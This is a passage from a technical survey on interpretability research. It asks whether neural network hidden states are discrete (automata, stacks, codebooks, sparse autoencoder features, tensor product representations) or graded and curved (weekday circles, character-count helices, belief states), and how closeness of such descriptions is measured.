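Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, offered a theoretical reason to expect automata in networks built from continuous numbers. Many networks pass their sums through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0.5 gives 0.62 and a sum of −0.5 gives 0.38. Multiply all the weights by 10 and the results become 0.993 and 0.007. Multiply them by 100 and the results are practically 1 and 0. Merrill studied the network that this process approaches:

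limiting network = lim f(x; Nθ) as N → ∞

where θ stands for all the weights. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) calls it a *saturated* network. In the limit, Merrill proved, simple recurrent networks and GRUs recognise exactly the languages that finite automata can. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, whose memory cells can keep growing) can also count.

Trained networks exceeded these limits. Merrill trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on strings made of some number of *a*'s, the same number of *b*'s and then a *c*, which a network can predict only by counting. The training strings had up to 1,000 *a*'s and the test strings at least 2,000. In theory, simple recurrent networks and GRUs should fail, but both scored 99.9% or better. When Merrill added a little random noise to the hidden states, their accuracy dropped to about 50%, while the LSTM stayed at 99.9%.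 The simple recurrent network and the GRU had apparently stored the count in fine differences between continuous values, which the noise wiped out.

Merrill defines a specific limit, whereas Smolensky's limitivism did not specify which limit networks are supposed to approach. The counting experiment shows that a network can do its task almost perfectly while far from Merrill's limit. A little noise during training may push a network towards discrete states.

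### Machine states in transformers

A transformer doesn't carry one state from each token to the next, so extracting an automaton from it requires choosing a vector to serve as the state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) does this, but describes the resulting transitions as more of a "simulation" than a true picture of how the transformer works. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the vector just before the output layer. They trained one-layer transformers on six simple languages, three times each, and recovered the exact target machine in 17 of the 18 cases.

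The even-or-odd task has one of the smallest machines of all, but the transformers trained on it got it right only on strings shorter than those they had trained on. On the last positions of longer strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers about half the time, which is no better than guessing. So a network trained on a task that a simple machine can solve doesn't necessarily contain that machine.

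Results improve when a transformer can write down its intermediate steps. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks with 60 states and had them output the current state after every step. Sixty combinations of previous state and input symbol lead to each new state. In the last layer, 90% of the MLP neurons each responded mainly to the combinations that lead to one state. However, the state is also the token the model has to write next, so neurons that select an output token would show the same pattern.

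It is hard to know whether the states a researcher finds in a network are the right ones. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) presents a test in which the correct states are known. A random process moves among four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step, and a small transformer receives only the symbols. X sorted the transformer's hidden states into four clusters, counted how often one cluster followed another, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities. The scores below measure the mismatch, so lower is better.

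| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

With clear symbols, the clusters recover the process well, but they do almost as well in a transformer with random weights. Training makes a clear difference only in the middle case. X also replaced hidden states with ones from other sequences. Replacements from a different cluster changed the output more than replacements from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 with clear symbols but only 0.002 with uninformative symbols. The clusters in the first row therefore affect the output, even though training did little to create them.

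A transformer can also predict such a process without tracking a state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on data of this type, whose attention layer collects the most recent symbols. Its output weights almost exactly match those of the best possible predictor based on the last eight symbols. Clustering its hidden states might well produce something like a state machine, even though the network uses a list of recent symbols.

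### Testing for a stack

Some tasks need more memory than a fixed set of states provides. To check nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), a program keeps a *stack*, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. The depth is the number of brackets still open. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in bracket strings and found that probes could read the depth from their hidden states.

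Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tested whether the network needs this information. The strings mix several types of bracket, each of which has to balance separately, so the network has to keep one depth for each type. The model has a single layer, and at each position it outputs the set of symbols that could come next. Singh trained a probe for the depth of one bracket type, found the main direction w in the probe's weights, and removed it from the hidden state:

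new state = h − α(w · h)w

As α rose from 0 (no change) to 1 (the direction fully removed), the share of strings that the model handled without any mistake fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

The collapse overstates the underlying change because a single error makes the whole string count as wrong. If a model were right at 95% of positions and its errors were independent, it would get only about 8% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. More importantly, Singh removed the direction after the last transformer layer, so the altered states passed only through the output head, the final linear layer that turns a hidden state into predictions. A closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth of its type is above zero, so the output head must receive some signal about depth. The experiment confirms that it does, but can't show that the transformer computes with a stack.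 Singh describes intervening in the middle of the network as the natural next step.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tested whether two-layer transformers use depth in a harder version of the task, and found that it mattered little. The strings had at least 20 types of bracket nested inside one another. The model has to know which bracket is at the top of the stack, and it can't work that out from depth alone. Probes could read the depth from the hidden states, but removing the directions they found barely changed the model's accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the bracket at the top of the stack lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when attention to a random position was blocked.

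In these models, no single hidden state needs to hold the whole stack, because attention retrieves the right bracket from the input when it is needed. Sharma and colleagues did find signs that depth helps to direct attention to the correct bracket. But searching only the hidden states for a stack would miss the retrieval itself, which is the most important part of the mechanism.

### Forcing a network to use a fixed list

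It is also possible to train a network so that its units are discrete from the start. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave parts of a transformer a *codebook*, a learned list of vectors called codes. Whenever such a part produces a vector, the codebook finds the k codes closest to it in direction and passes on their sum instead:

output = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

With k = 1 and the codes [1, 0] and [0, 1], the vectors [0.9, 0.2] and [0.7, 0.3] both become [1, 0], so later layers can't react to the difference between them. The codebooks sit after attention heads, MLP blocks or both, just before the result joins the residual stream, so they make each layer's contribution to the hidden state discrete rather than the hidden state itself.

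Tamkin and colleagues added the codebooks to trained networks and continued training so that the networks could adapt. They first tried this on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. Every state has a two-digit name, and the model reads and writes one digit at a time. In a network with k = 1, they found some codes that were active on one particular state and others on a particular digit of one state, such as the 0 in state 40. The machine has 686 such combinations of digit and state, while each MLP layer contributes only 128 numbers to the hidden state. As detectors of states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

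The researchers then replaced the code for one state with the code for another. When they did this in all the relevant MLP layers, the network's predictions nearly matched those it would make in the new state. Changing a single layer had much less effect, so several layers jointly hold the information.

The network with the cleanest codes was much worse at the task. The original model made valid moves 96.77% of the time, while the k = 1 network that Tamkin and colleagues analysed did so 63.65% of the time. Raising k to 128 increased this to 95.82%, but every vector is then a sum of 128 codes, which is far harder to read.

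Codebooks similarly reduced the accuracy of language models. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 50.52% of the time. With codebooks on its attention heads and k = 8, it reached 46.68%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 46.75%, so adding the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as using a model less than half the size. With k = 64, the codebook model reached 48.44%. Switching on codes related to football still raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

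Adding codebooks also changes the network. The codes describe the retrained network, and the original may not have had such units.

### How sparse autoencoders work

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) leaves the network alone. It is a separate small model that learns to rebuild the network's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, using only a few of them at a time. An encoder decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds the features up:

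z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the hidden state and ĥ the rebuilt version. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so z is a list of strengths, many of which are exactly zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises the use of features. A larger λ leads to more zeros in z (*Position*, 2025). The SAE learns its features without labels, and people then try to name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

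There is a trade-off between the two terms. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 3, then with λ = 1 the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.5. The SAE understates the feature's strength by 0.5 even though its direction is exactly right. A second feature with a true strength of 0.4 gets a strength of zero, because any positive strength would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. A higher λ therefore makes the description simpler but leaves more of the hidden state unexplained.

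A common variant, the top-k SAE, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest strengths at their full value and sets the rest to zero. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that this gives more precise control over how many features are active.

Zhang and McCoy measured how well SAEs rebuild the vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", which all follow the same template, with 77 possible nouns and five verbs. Top-k SAEs reached an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for three language models, and 0.98 or 0.99 for three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for uses such as search.

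These SAEs were not very sparse, though. The ones Zhang and McCoy selected for the language models used 64 or 128 features at once to represent sentences that differ in only three words. Ordinary text varies far more, so a high R² on a single template is weak evidence of how well SAEs would reconstruct hidden states in general.

Learning the units from data also involves human judgement. Zhang and McCoy searched over dictionary sizes, values of k and learning rates, and for the embedding models they picked SAEs whose sparsity matched what people would expect. Features like "doctor as subject" appeared only after they repeatedly restarted unused features during training. In X's test with four known states, adding a small SAE did not help recover them.

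### Present or absent, and how strongly

SAE features are discrete in that each one is either active or exactly zero on a given input, so one can list the features that are present. But an active feature can have any positive strength, and the decoder uses that strength. The codes in a codebook don't vary in strength, and neither do the filler-role pairs in a fitted TPR, where "cats as subject" adds the same vector every time it occurs.

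How strongly a feature is active may carry information that its name leaves out. Many features make sense to people only when they are strongly active, and the meaning of low values is often unclear. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested this by allowing only the values 0 and 1, which brings SAEs close to codebooks. The rebuilt vectors became less accurate, but at first the features seemed much easier to interpret. The binary SAEs also produced more features that were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. Once the researchers corrected for how often features were active, ordinary SAEs were slightly more interpretable. They suggest that units with several mixed meanings may be impossible to eliminate, in which case a list of which features are present will always leave something out.

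### Whether "cats as subject" has parts

SAE features are atomic, meaning that the dictionary doesn't record any parts inside them. "Cats as subject" and "cats as object" are therefore two unrelated entries, as in the plain sum that gives every pairing its own vector. Zhang and McCoy argue that natural language would need an impractically large number of such entries. A defender of SAEs could answer that the dictionary needs entries only for combinations that occur and matter to the network.

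Zhang and McCoy also derive SAE features from a TPR. In the earlier example, *cats* is [2, 1], *subject* is [1, 3] and *object* is [2, 1]. If *dogs* is [1, −2], then "cats chase dogs", without its verb, is the grid with rows [4, 7] and [−3, 1]. Multiplying the grid by the unbinding vector [−0.2, 0.4] reads out the subject as [2, 1], the vector for *cats*. Its inner product with *cats* is 5 and with *dogs* is 0.

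These steps are linear, so they combine into a single set of weights for each feature. For "cats as subject" the weights are [−0.4, 0.8, −0.2, 0.4], applied to the four numbers of the grid in order. For "cats as object" they are [1.2, −0.4, 0.6, −0.2]. On this sentence the first set gives 5 and the second gives 0, as two SAE features should. Both sets come from the same *cats* vector, but someone who saw only the weights would have no reason to connect them.

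With a real network, the first step is to recover the grid from the hidden state. The grid often has more numbers than the hidden state, in which case no exact inverse exists. Zhang and McCoy used an approximate inverse, which worked, though they have no principled explanation of why. They then built an SAE with one feature for each filler-role pair and compared it with trained SAEs, which included the top-k SAEs and others trained with labels for the pair each feature should detect. The table gives the R² of each SAE and of the TPR itself.

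| Model | Top-k SAE | SAE trained with labels | SAE built from the TPR | TPR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.929 | 0.940 |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.644 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.742 |

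The SAEs built from TPRs average 0.96, compared with 0.98 for both kinds of trained SAE. Their features also respond to the right words. When one sentence contains a role-filler pair and another doesn't, the matching feature is stronger on the first about 99% of the time on average. If hidden states are TPRs, SAEs would be expected to decompose them, so the success of SAEs is not evidence against roles and fillers.

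The SAEs' high R² is weaker support for TPRs than it looks. For the three language models, the TPR alone reaches only 0.64 to 0.74, while the SAE built from it reaches at least 0.98. The TPR has to predict the hidden state from the three words, but the SAE receives the hidden state itself, measures it along 159 directions (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs) and rebuilds it from those measurements. The graded strengths of its features can therefore carry variation unrelated to which words are present. Neither R² nor the test of whether features respond to the right words measures how many features are active at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the constructed SAEs are sparse.

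It also doesn't show that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" share a part. These sentences contain 82 different words, and the TPRs gave each word a vector of 128 or 256 numbers. Because the vectors have more dimensions than there are words, they can all be at right angles to one another, and the matrix W can then assign any vector to each filler-role pair. A TPR of this size could therefore fit 159 unrelated vectors perfectly.

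Leaving some pairs out of the fitting is a better test. If a TPR has been fitted to *cats* only as a subject, it can predict the vector for *cats* as an object only if the two vectors share a part. A dictionary of atomic features would have no entry for the missing pair. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy held out some pairs and found that the TPRs generalised to them. This supports shared parts, at least where the network itself had been trained on the word in both positions. The networks that often failed on "hedgehog" in a new position behaved more as we would expect if their units were atomic.

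## The view that encodings are graded or curved

Fillers, machine states and codebook entries are either present or absent. Some researchers think such discrete units are the wrong starting point, because much of what a network represents comes in degrees, such as how full a line of text is or how likely one reading of the input is. A discrete description might still fit such a network's hidden states fairly well, but only by rounding them. If later layers use the differences that rounding removes, the description leaves out part of how the network works.

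### Days of the week on a circle

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one. They grouped the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how similar their directions were, then examined the part of the hidden state that each group reproduces. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the part reproduced by one group. The same was true of the months and the years of the twentieth century in other groups.

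Something that needs two coordinates could still be two separate features, such as latitude and longitude, rather than a single two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 0 must have 1 or −1 as its second, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle does not change this. Real data fit the definition only to a degree. When the researchers scored 1,000 groups of features on how closely they fit it, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

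A circular encoding suits calendar arithmetic. If the days of the week sit at equal angles, adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, and the same turn takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task with months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly.

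To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the day's token with its average over all prompts, then moved that average to the new day's point on the circle, so that the vector kept nothing else specific to the original prompt. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt that named the new day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, where the angle determined which day the model started counting from. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, so having the circle does not guarantee that a network can calculate with it.

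### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described in detail how a model computes with a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. ("Manifold" here means a curve or surface on which the hidden states lie.) The model receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains and whether the next word will fit.

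Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. If the averages lay on a straight line, a linear readout could only rise or fall with the count, so it couldn't respond more strongly to 42 than to both 30 and 60. Giving each count its own dimension would solve that problem but would require 150 dimensions. The researchers argue that the curve is a good compromise between the two.

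The curve also makes it easy to compare quantities. Suppose, as a simplification, that a count of c characters sits at c degrees on a circle and a line width of w characters at w degrees. An attention head that turns the count by 5 degrees before taking the inner product gets

cos(w − c − 5)

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. Some of the model's heads do something similar with the more complicated curves, and several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate. If the counts had unrelated vectors, no single turn would work for all of them, and a head would have to learn every matching pair of count and width separately.

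Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with an edit like the one that moved *clever* from the doctor to the lawyer. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when limited to the six dimensions.

A dictionary of discrete features, learned by a method related to SAEs, represents the same curve with ten features. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. If both are active, the count is between about 45 and 55, but only their relative strengths show where in that range it falls. A list of which features are active would therefore lose most of the information about the count, but with the strengths included, the ten features closely reproduce the 150 averages. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues treat the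 features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

It is less clear how much the exact shape matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that its representations of character counts followed a chosen shape. An idealised helix worked slightly better than an evenly spaced line, with average line-breaking errors of 7.3 and 8.4 characters respectively. Training the model directly on line-breaking reduced the error to 4.6, yet over the full range of counts its hidden states matched the helix barely better than before (R² rose from 0.18 to 0.19). The task apparently does not require a close match to the idealised helix.

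### A sum of curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn these cases into a general model. They write the hidden state as a sum of points, each taken from a different curve or surface:

hidden state = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

For example, m₁ could be a temperature and f₁ the function that maps each temperature to a point on a curve. Only a few curves contribute to any one hidden state. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

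Curved arrangements have been found in Llama-3.1-8B for age, temperature, colour and several other concepts. Moving a hidden state gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's output probabilities smoothly.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained five kinds of SAE on the model. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant features that each covered a stretch of it, even though a handful of features could in principle reproduce a whole circle, which spans only two dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features tracked the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. They think this explains why strengthening a single SAE feature often fails to control a model well, since doing so pushes the hidden state off the curve. On their account, the SAE's features still capture the curve together, but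 looking at them one at a time doesn't reveal it.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers draw these curves through a limited number of points. The seven days of the week, for example, could be separate states that happen to lie in a circle, with nothing meaningful between them. Engels and colleagues noticed this possibility and found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

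Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea and found little support for it. They moved the hidden state for a day around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement had a much smoother effect. A smooth change after a late edit doesn't show that the model's representation of the day is continuous, because few layers remain to sharpen the differences. Bhalla and colleagues analysed hidden states from layer 19, between the two layers that Gupta and colleagues edited.

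Clock times shifted the hidden states around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a hidden state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a different direction, which encoded early versus late, changed it by one to two hours.

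They then collected about 50,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. They used a third of these to locate the circle and analysed the rest. The hidden states for any one day were widely scattered. But when the researchers ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven hidden states, most of the scatter disappeared and seven clusters remained. The preceding text mainly shifts all the days together, much as it would if the hidden state were the sum of a vector for the context and a vector for the day.

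These results favour a discrete description of which day it is, but one experiment also found a graded response to uncertainty. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the day became less certain. With an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence left no doubt about the day, a difference that recording only "Monday" would lose.

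Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete, which makes them a favourable case for finding discrete states. Nobody has yet run the same tests on colour or temperature. The scores for the names of the days also account for part, but not all, of the step-like pattern. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and others, which found that Llama does calendar arithmetic with base-10 addition, so the model may not normally calculate with a circle, even if edits to one can work.

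### Beliefs about a two-state machine

Even when a machine with a few discrete states generates the data, the best way to predict the data involves a continuous quantity. For example, suppose a machine is always in state A or state B. In state A it emits x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time, and in state B it emits x 20% of the time and y 80% of the time. After each symbol, it switches state with 10% probability.

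A network that receives only the symbols can't be sure of the state. The best it can do is keep track of the probability that the machine is in A. This starts at 0.5. After an x, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.8, and allowing for a possible switch gives

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Repeating the calculation for each new symbol gives the following values:

| Symbols so far | Probability of state A | Probability that the next symbol is x |
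|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| x | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| x x | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| x x y | 0.547 | 0.528 |

A is the more likely state after both "x x" and "x x y", but the chance that x comes next is 70% in one case and 53% in the other. A predictor that stored only the more likely state would miss this difference. A researcher who sorted a network's hidden states into one cluster per machine state, as Abdullah X did in the test with four known states, would also miss it.

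The probabilities assigned to the possible states are called a *belief state*. Several studies have found that trained transformers represent belief states. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Beliefs in Feedback* to pairs of machines, called agents, where each one's output affects what the other does next. They trained small transformers on the combined sequence of outputs. A linear map recovered the correct belief state for each agent from the final layer's hidden states, with an R² of at least 0.992.

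To edit these beliefs, they first approximated the hidden state as a constant plus a matrix times each agent's belief state. They then changed the belief about one agent only:

edited state = hidden state + E(new belief − old belief)

where E is the matrix for that agent. An ideal predictor whose belief about that agent had changed in the same way provided the target. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited output and this target.

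Partial edits are better evidence that the encoding is continuous. When the researchers moved the belief halfway from old to new, the output matched the ideal prediction for the halfway belief. By the standard measure of difference between probability distributions, the output was at least 16 times further from the ideal predictions for both the old and new beliefs. Most of these halfway beliefs would not arise from any actual sequence, so the network can't simply have memorised the right output for each.

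The edits did not always work. In one pair of agents that included a different kind of machine, changing the belief about one agent left the output further from the target than making no edit. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why. They made all of these edits after the last transformer layer, as Singh did when editing bracket depth, so the results show that the output depends continuously on the belief, but not that the earlier layers compute by updating beliefs. The transformers had four layers and read sequences of eight tokens, and no one has tested such edits in a large language model.

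The transformers represented graded beliefs about each agent separately. Tracking every combination of states for three agents would take up to 728 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs need only 24, and the dimensionality of the hidden states matched the smaller number. Networks can therefore divide a representation into discrete parts whose contents are continuous.

### Storing order by size

In 2024, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Potts, Christopher Manning and Atticus Geiger reported a different kind of continuous code in small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence. According to their paper, these networks store the token at each position at a different scale, instead of giving each position its own directions.

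A toy version has two letters, A as [1, 0] and B as [0, 1], with the second letter of a sequence multiplied by 0.1. Then

AA = [1.1, 0], AB = [1, 0.1], BA = [0.1, 1], BB = [0, 1.1]

A decoder can identify the first letter from the larger number, subtract that letter's contribution, multiply the remainder by ten and read the second letter. A linear probe for the second letter fails because the four vectors lie on a line in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, so no single cut separates the sequences ending in A from those ending in B.

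This is a counterexample to the strong claim that networks encode concepts only as directions, but it doesn't rule out a tensor product representation (TPR). In the toy case, the roles are the numbers 1 and 0.1, and multiplying each letter's vector by its role and adding the results gives exactly these vectors. Linear unbinding still fails, because the roles are not linearly independent.

Zhang and McCoy make this reply using three kinds of recurrent network, which they trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In the two gated kinds, linear probes could not recover the number at every position, but TPRs fitted to those networks could still reach perfect substitution accuracy. Zhang and McCoy did not check whether these networks stored order by scale, so the result shows only that a TPR can succeed where linear probes do not.

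### Near-discrete codes and how they change

Networks that count objects seem to develop something close to symbols for numbers. In *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) used edits to match parts of a recurrent network's hidden state to a variable holding the current number. They found consistent, discrete representations of number, but these changed during training and could keep changing after the network reliably solved the task. The researchers compare this to recent findings that children learn to count exactly only gradually.

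The significance of these changes depends on what varies. If the vectors for all the numbers drift together, the discrete description is still correct and only its parameters need refitting. If instead the variable itself becomes a better or worse account of the network's behaviour, being a symbol is a matter of degree. Grant and colleagues favour the second interpretation and call symbolic variables graded.

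In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that networks should use both symbolic and continuous codes because language has both kinds of structure. English speakers have to choose between "is" and "are", but no rule determines exactly when to use "swift" instead of "fast". Even agreement has borderline cases, as in "a group of students is/are crossing the street". Networks can handle this mixture because the sigmoid and similar functions can act either gradually or almost like an on-off switch.

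Boleda's evidence for near-discrete codes comes mainly from grammar. In one older translation model, changing one neuron's value turned the French translation of "supported" from the past tense into the present. Some attention heads link a possessive such as "its" to its noun and do little else. However, Boleda counts a code as near-discrete when a small part of the network handles one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. Meeting this criterion shows that the information is localised, but the code could still be graded, because a single neuron can take many values and the output has to be in one tense or the other however the network represents tense.

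### Symbols in the problem or in the network

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest that symbols may describe the problem better than they describe the solution. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which specifies what problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which specifies how. Grammar, logic and programming languages generate much of the data that people and language models learn from, so symbols help characterise what both have to learn. On this account, neural networks describe the processes that approximate a solution.

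For example, the two-state machine that generates the data is discrete, but a predictor of that data does best with a continuous probability.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that behaviour once thought to require symbols no longer proves that a mind contains them. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. People's behaviour is also less rule-like than symbolic theories imply. Like language models, people judge whether an argument is valid less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. This position is compatible with the role-filler account, which McCoy, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how symbolic the internal workings of networks are, but say the answer probably lies between a full symbol system and none at all.

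The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* makes a more thoroughly connectionist case. It holds that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, mostly by using external tools such as written equations, and internalise them only approximately. For example, adults who are taught something new in experiments may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90% of the time. The strength of neural networks is that they can learn rules and exceptions together, as with the English past tense.

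The essay's main example is mathematics. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that had to reason in the formal language Lean reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next year, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold, and a general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. These results are good evidence against building strict symbolic steps into a reasoning system. They don't settle what the hidden states are like, since a network could reason informally with vectors that still represent "subject" and "object" separately.

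### Continuous fillers and blended roles

The defenders of TPRs have a good reply to much of this, because a TPR is discrete only in how people have used it. Its fillers are vectors, and nothing prevents seven of them from lying on a circle. A TPR fitted to sentences about days could learn that arrangement and still treat Monday and Tuesday as separate fillers. It could also represent uncertainty by mixing fillers. With a vector for each state of the two-state machine, a belief of 0.74 would be

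0.74 × f(A) + 0.26 × f(B)

bound to the role "current state". With two agents, each would have its own role. Roles can be mixed too, as in Smolensky's analysis of the *t* in *petit ami*.

This reply is still theoretical for language models, because no one has yet fitted a TPR with continuous fillers or blended roles to a language model and tested whether it does better. Zhang and McCoy suggest that all-or-nothing pairs may be why their SAEs built from TPRs did slightly worse than trained SAEs.

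Such a test would need to constrain the mixture of fillers and roles for each input, because a TPR that can use any mixture can fit almost anything and predicts very little. In the two-state example, Bayes' rule fixes the mixture before anyone looks at the network. The measured quantity could do the same for temperature or a character count, but no one has a rule for setting the mixture in advance for the difference between "swift" and "fast".

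## How closeness is measured and whether the leftover matters

On each of these views, some description comes close to a network's hidden states, but researchers measure closeness in different ways. Some compare the vectors. Others put the approximation into the network and compare the output with either the network's usual output or the correct answer. An approximation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. None of these approximations matches a trained network exactly, so what the leftover part of the hidden states contains also matters.

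### Distance between vectors

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), which is also what most fitting methods minimise:

MSE = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / d

Here h is a hidden state, ĥ is its approximation, d is how many numbers each contains, and the average runs over the test inputs. A perfect approximation has an MSE of 0, but any other value is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hidden states vary. When Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the MSE was 0.516 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.035 for Qwen3-8B. The MSE for GPT-OSS-20B is about 15 times larger, but that model's hidden states also vary far more.

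Explained variance corrects for this by dividing the squared error by the total variation:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. By this measure, the GPT-OSS fit is slightly better than the Qwen3 fit, at 0.74 against 0.71. An approximation that does worse than always guessing the average has a negative R². Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained instead, which is 1 − R².

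R² counts all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10, so its variance is 100, and later layers ignore it. The second is 1 or −1, so its variance is 1, and the network answers "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each value is equally likely. Now compare two approximations that each reproduce one coordinate perfectly and set the other to its average, 0:

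| Coordinate reproduced | R² | Outputs that match the network's |
|---|---|---|
| First (variance 100) | 100/101 = 0.99 | 50%, by guessing |
| Second (variance 1) | 1/101 = 0.01 | 100% |

A method that minimises squared error and can keep only one coordinate will keep the first, so its approximation will be useless despite an excellent R².

### Rogue dimensions

Real language models have coordinates a little like the first one. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate comparisons between hidden states while mattering little to the model's behaviour. To keep such dimensions from dominating the fit, McCoy and colleagues rescale every coordinate before fitting a TPR to a language model:

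z = (h − μ) / σ

where μ is the coordinate's average and σ its standard deviation. This is called *z-scoring*. It discards nothing, because multiplying by σ and adding μ restores the original vector, and McCoy and colleagues do this before they put an approximation into GPT-OSS. It only changes which errors the fitting treats as serious.

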